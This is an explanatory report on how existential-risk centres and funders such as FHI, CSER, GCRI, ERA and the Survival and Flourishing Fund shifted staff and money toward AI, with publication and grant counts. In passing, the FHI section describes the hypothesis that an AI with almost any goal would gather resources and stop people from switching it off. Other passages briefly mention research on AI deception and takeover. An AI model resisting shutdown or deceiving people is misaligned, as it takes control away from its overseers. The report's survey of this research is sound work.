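# The shift of existential-risk research centers toward AI

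## What the broad existential-risk centers are and how they set priorities

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change or artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Worry about such events became widespread with the first nuclear weapons, but researchers began to treat the subject as a separate field only in the 2000s. The field is still small. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) searched an open catalog of scholarly work for the field's two main terms and found around 10 documents from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023. Some of these mention the subject only in passing.

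Most scholars of existential risks specialize in one, but a handful of centers, most of them founded between 2005 and 2015, set out to study them all. Many of these centers, and the funders and training programs around them, have since devoted a growing share of their staff, money and public messaging to AI. Whether this shift was right depends partly on how one defines existential risk and partly on how one compares the value of spending on different risks.

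### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from or cope with an endurable disaster, however horrible, while a terminal one kills or irreversibly cripples its victims. An existential risk is both global and terminal, which means that its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan both fall outside the definition, because humanity could eventually recover.

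Six years later, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Cirkovic, popularized a wider category. A global catastrophic risk is one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, and existential risks are the most severe subset. Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledged that the term is imprecise and gave two examples to show roughly where it applies. A major earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage is too small, while an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion counts, even if some region escapes it. Anything in between is a matter of judgment. Catastrophes of the larger size have happened many times, including the Black Death and both world wars.

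Current usage is similar. Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, for example through a global collapse without recovery. Global catastrophic risk means a risk of death or serious harm to a large part of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. In practice, the two terms overlap. Seth Baum (2015), who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote on an online forum that his institute concentrates on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is roughly what others call existential risk.

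Whether a center ranks global catastrophic risks or existential risks can change which risk comes first. Suppose, for illustration, that a regional nuclear war has a 10 percent chance of happening this century and would kill 100 million people, while an out-of-control AI system has a 0.1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion. Someone ranking global catastrophic risks by expected deaths would put the war first, with 10 million deaths against 8 million for AI. Someone ranking existential risks would put AI first and exclude the war because the survivors would rebuild, unless they thought the war could lead to a permanent catastrophe.

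The arithmetic depends on the ethical question of how much weight to give people who might live in the future. Bostrom and Cirkovic noted that how much worse an existential catastrophe is than a lesser one depends very sensitively on this weight. If future people count as much as the 8 billion alive now, the harm of extinction includes the loss of every later generation, and even a very small probability of it can outweigh the war.

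None of this automatically puts AI first. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life might end suddenly, roughly by probability, though he stressed that the ranking was mainly meant to start a discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in third. "Badly programmed superintelligence", meaning a machine that is far cleverer than people but has the wrong goals, came fourth. Engineered pathogens came fifth and natural disease ninth.

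### The centers

Bostrom and Cirkovic also gave a practical reason for studying these hazards together. Attention is scarce, and people who look at risks one at a time may become "unduly fixated on the one or two dangers" that happen to have caught the imagination of the public or experts. They may also fail to notice when a precaution against one risk makes another worse.

By then Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. The institute began in 2005 with an initial term of three years. By FHI's own account, its philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists worked on existential risk and, increasingly, AI, as well as subjects such as human enhancement, forecasting and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts, and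 the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Baum and Tony Barrett set up the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011. The think tank tries to connect scholarship with decisions in government and industry. It still works on a wide range of topics. Baum (2026) lists recent work on the decline of democratic participation, the chance that language models will take over the world (he thinks this is unlikely to happen soon), the wars in Iran and Ukraine, and the effects of militaries on catastrophic risk.

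The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. CSER's *About us* page lists its subjects as biological risk, environmental risk, AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. Since 2023 CSER has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, whose *Our Research* page shows that CSER's two sister centers both work on AI.

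The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark started in 2014, is an advocacy group and grantmaker independent of any university. Its *Our mission* page lists advanced AI, militarized AI, nuclear war and "new pro-social platforms" as its current focus, with climate change, biological risk and biodiversity as further topics.

The Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago, founded by the physicist Daniel Holz, is one of two younger programs that teach as much as they research. Holz also chairs the board that helps set the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' symbolic countdown to catastrophe. According to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), XLab offers an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?" and has run a ten-week summer research fellowship since 2022. The University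 of Chicago's call for the 2025 fellowship covered AI, pathogens, nuclear weapons and "risk multipliers" such as climate-induced migration, but a notice for the *Summer Research Fellowship (2026)* mentions only AI safety, nuclear security and their intersection.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) began in 2020. According to Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, it grew out of a course on preventing human extinction that the physician Stephen Luby teaches with Paul Edwards. The publications on the Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* page suggest how broad SERI's work is. One examines the mental health of adolescents in flooded parts of Bangladesh, and another examines the risk that language models escalate military crises.

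### The funders

Two funders matter most here. The larger is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in 2017. When it announced its new name, it said it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across more than a dozen causes, including malaria, farm animals and housing (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has funded AI safety since 2015.

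The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds with money from Tallinn, the CSER co-founder. Tallinn and a panel of "recommenders" enter numerical estimates of how much good an additional grant to each applicant would do, and these estimates determine the allocation. The totals in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* add up to about $34 million. For 2026 the fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including $2 million to $4 million in a separate round for climate change. This was one of three themes that the fund said earlier rounds may not have supported.

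Much of this money comes from a few funders. FLI has funded XLab, and Open Philanthropy has funded both XLab and SERI, though on different terms. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* records $1.5 million in January 2021 for student education about global catastrophic risks in general. According to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*, XLab received two grants totaling $380,800 in 2025 through a call for work that builds capacity to address risks from "transformative AI" (AI powerful enough to remake society), although its fellows could also work on other existential risks. Three grants to two programs are too few to establish a trend, but they show how a broad program can come to draw on an AI budget.

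### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Coefficient Giving compares causes by three criteria, which are common currency in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Tractability is how much further progress new funding can buy. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already attracts. One can write them as a product that gives the value of one more dollar:

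> value of one more dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness
>
> importance = good done per 1% of the problem solved
>
> tractability = % of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources
>
> neglectedness = % increase in resources per extra dollar

The units cancel, leaving good done per dollar. Suppose disease A will kill 1 million people and disease B will kill 10 million, and a 1 percent increase in resources solves 0.1 percent of either problem. The only other difference is the budget.

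| | Budget | Lives saved per 1% solved | % solved per 1% more resources | % increase per dollar | Cost of saving one life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease A | $10 million | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | $100 |
| Disease B | $1 billion | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 | $1,000 |
| Disease A, once donors notice it | $1 billion | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 | $10,000 |

Disease A is a tenth as deadly as disease B, but while disease A has little funding, an extra dollar spent on it does ten times as much good. Once the funding arrives, an extra dollar does only a tenth as much good as it would against disease B, even though disease A kills as many people as before. A priority that was right when a funder set it can therefore go out of date, and much of the argument about AI since 2023 is about whether this has happened.

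Coefficient Giving's own showcase example is lead poisoning, which causes around a million deaths a year. Before it assembled a joint fund of more than $125 million, philanthropists were spending only $10 million to $15 million a year on the problem, less than 1 percent of the funding for tuberculosis or malaria. There was also good evidence that the problem was tractable. After Bangladesh acted against contaminated turmeric, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30 percent.

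The formula works less well for existential risks. The table holds tractability fixed, but in a new field the first researchers may have to work out the basic questions before more money can achieve much, and a discovery may suddenly create useful work for thousands of people. Neglectedness also depends on whose resources are counted. Coefficient Giving counts only philanthropic money, but governments or companies may spend heavily on a problem that few donors support.

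Importance is the hardest of the three to estimate, because for an existential risk it includes the probability of something that has never happened. Asteroids are the easy case, since craters record past impacts. For many other risks, Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledged, analysts have to rely largely on plausibility arguments, analogies and subjective judgment. Two careful people using the same formula can therefore disagree by a factor of a thousand. Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis less illuminating for grants with goals like reducing the probability of catastrophic bioterrorism, and relies more on qualitative rankings for them.

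### Four views of the priority

Four views of how much priority AI deserves have developed from these disagreements, and many people hold more than one. The first is that AI should be the top priority because it is the most likely cause of a permanent catastrophe and leaves little time for prevention. Supporters of this view often cite the probability estimates of the philosopher Toby Ord, formerly of FHI.

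Others think AI matters mainly because of how it affects other dangers. Holz told Physics Today that the worry is generally "AI plus something else", citing nuclear command and control, infrastructure, cyberattacks and disinformation. A third group would keep studying many risks together. CSER's director, S. M. Amadae, says a volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter can all cause food shortages, so one measure may protect against several of these risks.

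The fourth view is distrust of how the field set the priority. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field and defines existential risk by the loss of vast amounts of future value. In their view, that definition rests on ethical assumptions that most people do not share, and it suits the interests of elites who are adding to the risk.

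## How the centers moved toward AI, from 2011 to 2026

The shift toward AI began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) around 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. It had three main causes. Some researchers came to believe that AI was the most important risk to study. Centers hired AI specialists, whose teams grew and sometimes became separate organizations. And donors, students, governments and AI companies began to want more work on AI.

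Knowing how much each cause contributed helps in judging the shift. If researchers changed their minds because of new arguments or evidence, anyone can check whether the arguments hold. But if centers mainly followed money and jobs, the shift may have gone further than the arguments support.

Most of the older centers never became AI centers. FHI shifted furthest toward AI and has since closed, while the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) still study many risks. Much of the change came through younger organizations. Some split off from a broad center to work only on AI, and others started with several risks and later narrowed to AI.

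### FHI changes its subject

FHI's main subject in its early years was human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or devices to make healthy people more capable. The European Union funded FHI's first major project, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and examined the ethics and social effects of enhancement. FHI chose the subject partly for financial reasons. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls that FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, Nick Bostrom, and that they sometimes had to study less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Sandberg wrote this history as an insider and says it is neither complete nor unbiased.

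FHI's researchers were already worried about AI. In 1997 Bostrom had predicted that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would arrive between 2004 and 2024, and AI was one of several subjects at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. But AI was not yet a core part of the institute's academic research.

That changed because of a book about existential risk in general that Bostrom began writing in 2009. While working on its chapter on AI, he found that machines far cleverer than people, especially ones that can improve themselves, raised many more questions than he had expected. The chapter grew into a long research project and then into a separate bestseller, *Superintelligence* (2014).

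Two ideas that FHI researchers developed in these years explain the worry. The first is that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still pursue a goal that harms people. The second is that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since both would help it reach the goal. A superintelligent machine might therefore be dangerous even if nobody meant it to be.

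Sandberg dates the start of FHI's pivot to January 2011, when it held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first conference explicitly about AI. Participants received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, and Demis Hassabis of the newly founded AI company DeepMind spoke. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. A program on the effects of future technology also began in 2011. It brought in Vincent Müller, whom Sandberg credits with much of the success of FHI's AI conferences, and produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimate that automation might threaten 47 percent of jobs.

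Meanwhile FHI wound down most of its research on enhancement. According to Sandberg, this was because enhancement seemed likely to matter much less over the coming years than AI and global catastrophic risks, and because the academic debate about it had settled into a few fixed positions.

The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, puts more weight on events outside Oxford. He writes that the latest "AI winter", a period of little progress in the field, was easing in the early 2010s, and FHI's staff began to spend more time on the risks and opportunities of AI. Both explanations may be right, but the order of events suggests that the change of belief came first. Bostrom started *Superintelligence* in 2009, when few mainstream thinkers expected AI to advance quickly, and FHI's funding grew substantially only after the book came out. However, both accounts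 rely heavily on people who worked at FHI, who may remember the pivot as more of an intellectual discovery than it was.

FHI's official aims did not reflect its shift toward AI. On its first website, in 2005, FHI promised "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". On the last version, from 2020, it still referred to "big picture questions for human civilisation". A center can evidently replace much of its work without narrowing its mission statement, so broad mission statements are weak evidence that the other centers have stayed broad.

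FHI kept working on the other catastrophic risks. AI mainly displaced its work on human enhancement, and as money came in FHI also set up a biosafety team. Team members attended a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva in 2017 and studied how to trace an engineered pathogen back to the laboratory that made it. In early 2020 they warned their colleagues to prepare to work from home. During the pandemic FHI researchers worked on a paper estimating how well various government measures reduced the spread of COVID-19. Sandberg ranks it among the ten most cited papers in the history of the journal *Science*.

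FHI could have done more on pandemics if it had been easier to run projects at Oxford. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project there, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. Ough reports that Kulveit was offered philanthropic money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because he would have used it to hire outside software engineers. In this case, university administration held back the work on biological risk, rather than a preference for AI or a lack of donors.

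### AI teams become AI organizations

Demand from outside the centers began to grow around 2015. That year, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) organized a conference on AI in Puerto Rico with help from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The conference led to an open letter supporting research on safe and beneficial AI, which CSER says thousands of research leaders signed. FLI also made its first AI grants that year, including $1.8 million to researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. By then, *Superintelligence* had impressed influential people in technology. Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject.

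CSER helped organize the Puerto Rico conference before its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015. But it was not an AI center even then. It also helped organize workshops at the Vatican on sustainability and climate change, which CSER says contributed to the papal encyclical on climate.

In 2016 CSER launched a separate center for AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million for ten years. Sandberg also counts it among FHI's AI projects, so it linked Oxford and Cambridge. It gave AI researchers at Cambridge another place to work, which may be one reason CSER did not have to become an AI center itself.

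Some staff moved into AI programs as the subject shifted. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, was FHI's administrator and then CSER's founding executive director. By January 2025, CSER listed him among its alumni as the director of a program called AI: Futures and Responsibility. The shift at Cambridge therefore looks smaller if one counts only CSER's staff than if one includes the centers and programs around it.

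FHI's researchers also had to win over the people who built AI, many of whom doubted there was any real science to AI safety. They began to publish regularly at AI conferences on questions such as how to design a system that does not resist when people interrupt it. This made the subject more respectable and in time led to jobs at AI companies. Jan Leike, who had spent time at FHI, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He led work at OpenAI on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and then moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

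FHI then added a second line of AI research. Even if someone worked out how to build safe AI, companies and governments might not use it, particularly if they were racing each other. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, which studied such policy problems. One of its researchers, Jeffrey Ding, wrote a report on China's AI capabilities that corrected several common misconceptions about competition with the United States. Others proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would share extraordinarily large profits with the rest of humanity.

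The program became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford and became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). According to Sandberg, it left to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy. Outside Oxford, GovAI could grow despite the freeze the faculty had placed on FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020.

The spin-off fitted FHI's usual way of working. Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse. It looked for neglected topics, showed that researchers could make progress on them, and handed them over once enough other people were interested. In its last years, FHI started programs on the moral status of digital minds and on how much a future civilization could achieve, so AI might not have remained its main subject.

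An organization with AI in its name is less free to change its focus. Its staff have specialized in AI, and its funders and partners expect it to work on AI. GovAI also has little reason to change, since its premise that AI would transform the world looks much more plausible than it once did. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its most productive research year yet and predicts that demand for its work will keep growing.

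The spin-offs can thus turn the field toward AI even if the broad centers hardly change. A center might have 20 researchers, 10 of whom work on AI. If the AI team leaves and doubles in size, and the center fills the empty posts with people who study other risks, the center will have no AI researchers, but half the researchers across both organizations will work on AI, the same share as before the split. If the center cannot hire replacements, as FHI could not, AI's share rises to two-thirds, although nobody has stopped working on another risk.

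Something similar happened at Stanford. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and is now independent. SERI's co-founder Stephen Luby still works on risks other than AI. Physics Today reports that he is helping design a bioreactor that turns waste methane into protein for fish farms, which might make food supplies more resilient in a catastrophe.

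### Programs that narrowed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. People who wanted to work on existential risk now had a much larger audience for AI than for most other risks.

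A summer fellowship for young researchers in Cambridge is the clearest example of a program that narrowed in these years. The student-focused Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative founded it during the pandemic. In December 2022 the fellowship became a separate nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), and advertised for people to lead its main subject areas, including AI safety and biosecurity. The summer 2023 program had 31 fellows and addressed dangers including extreme climate change, AI, future pandemics and nuclear weapons, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship* (2023).

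ERA's fellowships are now about AI. Its ten-week program for early 2027 has tracks on AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety, and ERA describes the program's purpose as reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Biology has returned only in combination with AI, in an additional fellowship on AI and biosecurity that ERA planned for the summer of 2026.

Open Philanthropy's descriptions of two grants show the change. Its *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* describes a grant of £661,720 for students who research "topics related to reducing existential risks". The next grant was £611,738 for a program that "focuses on reducing risks from advanced AI", according to Open Philanthropy's description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance*.

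The second grant was about 8 percent smaller than the first, which is some evidence that Open Philanthropy did not pay ERA to drop the other risks. The evidence is weak because ERA may have expected to lose its funding if it stayed broad, and the grant records do not show what the two sides discussed.

ERA's organizers turned toward AI because they thought AI safety was important and saw a timely opportunity to influence how the technology developed. They also had practical reasons. ERA shared an office with the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and several independent AI projects, which made it easy to find mentors and research managers who knew about AI. Its AI alumni also seemed to be doing especially well. Four of the six alumni whose careers ERA highlighted were working on AI safety.

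The organizers' explanation was that people starting their careers can make a difference more easily in a young field like AI safety than in an established one like nuclear policy or climate change. They did not conclude that fellows who studied other risks were less able. If their explanation is right, the people running a training program might reasonably choose AI even if they thought nuclear war was equally dangerous.

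However, this reasoning can reinforce itself. More AI mentors and jobs help AI fellows do better, which is a reason to train more of them, and they then become the next mentors. Six selected careers are also too few to show that AI fellows do better. If a program had trained mostly AI researchers, most of its success stories would be about AI researchers even if they did no better than other fellows.

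Like ERA, the Legal Priorities Project shifted toward AI. It began as a group of legal scholars interested in how the law could protect future generations, and its research agenda covered AI, engineered pathogens, and the design of government institutions. It is now the Institute for Law and AI.

The AI winter had ended long before these programs narrowed, and the arguments in *Superintelligence* were about a decade old. The main changes were that AI had become far more capable and that many more people wanted to fund, study or regulate it. So outside demand probably played a larger part in this second wave than it had at FHI in 2011. But the two causes overlap, since a sudden jump in AI's abilities is also a good reason to believe that dangerous AI may arrive sooner.

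### Centers that kept their range

CSER continued to study a broad range of risks over the same years. Its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*, from about 2020, lists four research areas, including AI. By January 2025, the menu on CSER's *Events* page listed seven. The three additions, none specifically about AI, were global systemic risk (failures that spread through connected systems such as food and finance), global justice, and the methods of studying global risk.

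A list of research areas does not show how many people work on each, but there are other signs that AI does not dominate CSER's work. Matthijs Maas's talk, *A primer and some reflections on recent CSER work (EAB talk)*, focused on the center's research on AI governance, his own specialty, and touched on some of its other work. He estimated that the talk covered less than half of what CSER had done in the previous few years.

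CSER has continued to hire for other risks. In the summer of 2026 it advertised for a researcher with a technical doctorate to study the global effects of environmental problems and design ways to reduce them. According to CSER's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment is funding the post until September 2028. A broad center can evidently find donors who care about something other than AI, although such funding ties a post to one risk, as an AI grant would.

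The center also works with people outside the university on several risks. One of its researchers developed a project on bond indexes to help large investors see where their money goes, so they can avoid fossil fuels or AI. Others have worked inside government agencies on subjects such as arms control and internet regulation. CSER has also taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders. Its director, S. M. Amadae, told Physics Today that the leaders were surprisingly easy to persuade to buy more types of weapons.

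In 2025 CSER opened a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience at the University of Cambridge. About 30 students from 14 countries joined the first class, with backgrounds including mathematics, medicine and politics. Students must take two core modules on the causes of global risks and ways to reduce them, a module on methods for studying the future, and at least four electives. They also write a dissertation of up to 12,000 words. CSER plans to admit its first PhD students in the autumn of 2027, who may be able to sit in on the master's modules.

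A degree like this makes it harder for a center to narrow its focus, because it needs staff who can teach core modules on several risks every year. But the university changes the electives each year to match its staff's research, so if CSER hired mostly AI researchers, the electives would probably shift toward AI too. For now, the degree is evidence of demand for broad training. According to Physics Today, its first graduates were moving into finance, the civil service, think tanks and other work.

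The evidence of a shift toward AI is more mixed at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab). Its call for summer fellows narrowed in 2026 but still included nuclear security. More than 100 students have attended the summer program, and past projects have examined how to deter a nuclear-armed Iran, how a nuclear winter would change the climate, how to detect pandemics in wastewater and whether AI systems deceive people. XLab also supports student research during the rest of the year, and in 2025 it organized a conference where Nobel laureates issued a declaration on preventing nuclear war.

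XLab's students are pulling it both toward AI and toward a broader study of existential risk. One of them, Jo Jiao, helped start an undergraduate group on AI safety, which invites speakers and offers its own fellowship. But XLab's founder, Daniel Holz, says its students want to be "broadly informed" and would not be satisfied if told to pick one threat. He hopes that XLab will eventually offer a degree and that existential risk will become its own discipline.

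Some organizations outside universities have also kept a broad focus. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids and AI. Its AI chapter is about military decision-making, so it treats AI as part of the older danger of war.

GCRI also still studies a range of risks, but it has almost disappeared. The think tank's core team peaked at five people in 2021 and 2022. By the end of 2024, after co-founder Tony Barrett took a job at the US Department of Homeland Security, only the director, Seth Baum, was left. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum wrote that the organization had considered disbanding. He blamed himself for much of the decline, but also described "a siloed environment more interested in targeted work on specific risks".

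Baum complained about specialization in general. A donor who gives only to pandemic prevention also has no reason to fund an institute that compares pandemics with nuclear war. GCRI's decline is therefore good evidence that broad work has become hard to sustain, but much weaker evidence that AI took its place. Like Bostrom and Cirkovic, Baum worries that work on one risk may make another worse.

GCRI continued to study a range of risks rather than try to recover by becoming an AI organization. Its five publications in 2024 included a survey of 168 scientists on the origin of COVID-19, a paper on climate change and two papers on AI. Baum has since turned toward politics, publishing seven articles on democracy and global catastrophic risk between April 2025 and July 2026. He now believes that experts like himself have helped cut ordinary citizens out of decisions by giving politically neutral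 advice directly to officials, and he wants experts to help citizens organize instead. He has studied AI since 2011 but lists it as only one of five subjects of his recent work.

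## How much of the work, staff and money goes to AI

Publications, grants, staff and public messaging all offer some evidence of how far the field as a whole has moved toward AI, but the evidence is mixed. AI accounts for about a quarter of the field's publications each year, and the mix of subjects has changed little since 2010. Yet AI received about 86 percent of the money in a recent grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and about 84 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI and biosecurity combined in 2025. Nobody appears to have counted researchers by subject across the centers. Public messaging is hard to classify because the same center can cover a broad range of risks in one place and focus almost entirely on AI in another.

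Some of the disagreement is about whether to measure the total amount that goes to AI or AI's share. If a funder doubles its grants for AI and for everything else, its AI total doubles but AI's share stays the same. The sources also cover different periods, since the publication record runs from 2000 to mid-2024 and the best grant figures start in 2024.

### Publications

Jehn and colleagues made the most detailed count of publications. On 3 July 2024 they searched the OpenAlex catalog for documents containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. Many were irrelevant, because "existential risk" can also refer to a threat to an industry or to someone with an illness.

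They sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents cite it too. If 100 documents in the collection cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, any two of them get a hundredth of a point for sharing it, but they get half a point for sharing a reference that no other document cites. Software then grouped strongly linked documents into clusters, so nobody had to decide in advance what the field's subjects were.

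Jehn and colleagues had to judge which clusters belonged to the field. They removed documents with few or no links to the rest, then eight clusters that most of the team thought irrelevant, and finally three small clusters with hardly any relevant documents. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters, some about a particular danger, such as AI, climate change or pandemics, and others about broader topics, such as governance and the foundations of the field.

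AI received the most emphasis, with climate change a close second. In a typical year, about a quarter of publications focus on AI, and nearly all the other clusters of publications cover it at least in part. Many of the other papers are not about any single hazard, so AI's share of the papers that are is larger than a quarter. If half of all papers were general, for example, AI would account for half of the rest.

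AI's share of papers shows little sign of a surge. General work on foundations and governance was more dominant between 2000 and 2010. Since then the proportions have stayed fairly similar, with slightly more variety in the last few years. The main changes were a steady decline in governance papers, the start of a cluster on food security and resilience in 2015, and a jump in pandemic papers in 2020. Jehn and colleagues also write that the field's attention to AI has "intensified over time". This is hard to reconcile with steady proportions, unless they mean that the number of AI papers has grown or that papers on other subjects discuss AI more.

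Nuclear war has no cluster. Jehn and colleagues suggest that this is because it has been a research subject since 1945, long before anyone used the term "existential risk". Researchers who simulate how a nuclear winter would affect harvests can publish without using the term. Ecosystem collapse is also largely missing, perhaps for the same reason. Most discussion of AI as a possible catastrophe, by contrast, dates from the last two decades, when the term already existed. The search therefore finds new hazards more easily than old ones. Other searches can give very different results. In Boyd and Wilson's search of the United Nations digital library, which Jehn and colleagues cite, 69 percent of the mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war.

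The count also does not measure what the broad centers produce, because OpenAlex mainly records which university an author works for and so cannot separate FHI from the rest of Oxford. The count leaves out a technical paper on how to stop a language model from deceiving its users unless the paper contains one of the two phrases. The AI cluster also includes papers arguing that people exaggerate the danger, and papers on whether machines deserve moral consideration.

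The lists of authors suggest that much of the AI research comes from outside the centers. Many of the most prolific authors work at a few organizations, including FHI, CSER, GCRI and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. But many of them write mainly about food security, and GCRI's Seth Baum, one of the two most prolific, publishes mostly on the foundations of the field. A small group wrote most of the papers on those two topics, while the AI papers have a wider range of authors. AI's share of the centers' own output may therefore be quite different from a quarter.

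A second bibliography, the Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), relies more on human judgment. CSER hosts it, and Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*. They searched Scopus, a commercial catalog, for a much longer list of terms, including "human extinction", "doomsday" and "collapse of civilization". In the first ten months, 51 participants marked 10,001 abstracts as relevant or irrelevant and tagged the specific risks each one covered.

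A paper qualified if it was explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of a global catastrophe, even if it didn't use the field's name for one. TERRA defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least about 10 million people. A paper on the probability that an asteroid will kill everyone would qualify, but one on the geological traces of a past impact would not. Shackelford and colleagues used the participants' decisions to train a neural network that picks out promising new papers, and at least one person checks each paper before it enters the bibliography.

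TERRA should therefore find some research on nuclear war that Jehn and colleagues missed, though a paper still has to match one of the search terms. TERRA's results also depend on who takes part, because people differ on what belongs in the field. Anyone could join, but CSER recruited through its own website, social media and a conference in Cambridge.

Jehn and colleagues found that the literature in *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, a bibliography from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has grown much like the literature in their own data, but they compared only the totals, not AI's share. TERRA is available for download, with monthly updates since June 2019. A new count by risk could show whether the literature has changed since ChatGPT came out. Jehn and colleagues' data include only one full year after ChatGPT's release, and many papers from that year must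 have been started before the release.

### Grants

Grants provide more recent evidence, but neither of the two main funders has a record going back to 2012. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, and SFF dates from 2019, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of grantmakers.

One outside count of SFF's 2025 round sorted the 89 recommended organizations into one or two categories each, based on the work described on their websites. The low estimate for a category includes only grants to organizations that clearly work mainly or entirely in it. The high estimate adds the full grant of every other organization that does some work in it. For example, a $1 million grant to an organization that works on both AI and biosecurity adds nothing to the low estimate for either category, $1 million to each high estimate, and $500,000 to each midpoint.

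| Category | Low | Midpoint | High | Midpoint as share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | $28.2 million | $29.4 million | $30.6 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.3 million | $2.6 million | $2.9 million | 7.5% |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.03 million | $0.16 million | $0.29 million | 0.5% |
| Various | $1.3 million | $2.1 million | $2.9 million | 6% |

The total was about $34.2 million. Only about $2.5 million went to organizations in two categories, so the method of splitting grants between categories makes little difference. AI received 82 percent even on the low estimate. Work on nuclear war and all other catastrophic risks besides AI and biological ones received about $161,000 combined. SFF's planned climate round for 2026 would be more than ten times that amount.

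It is less clear how much AI's share has risen. The person who made the 2025 count did not count earlier rounds as carefully, but had the impression that AI was already the largest category in them and received less than half the money, with more going to nuclear war and general resilience. The 2025 count considered only what organizations had done in the previous two years, because many earlier grantees had since turned to AI. If SFF kept funding such an organization, AI's share of SFF's grants would rise even though the money went to the same people.

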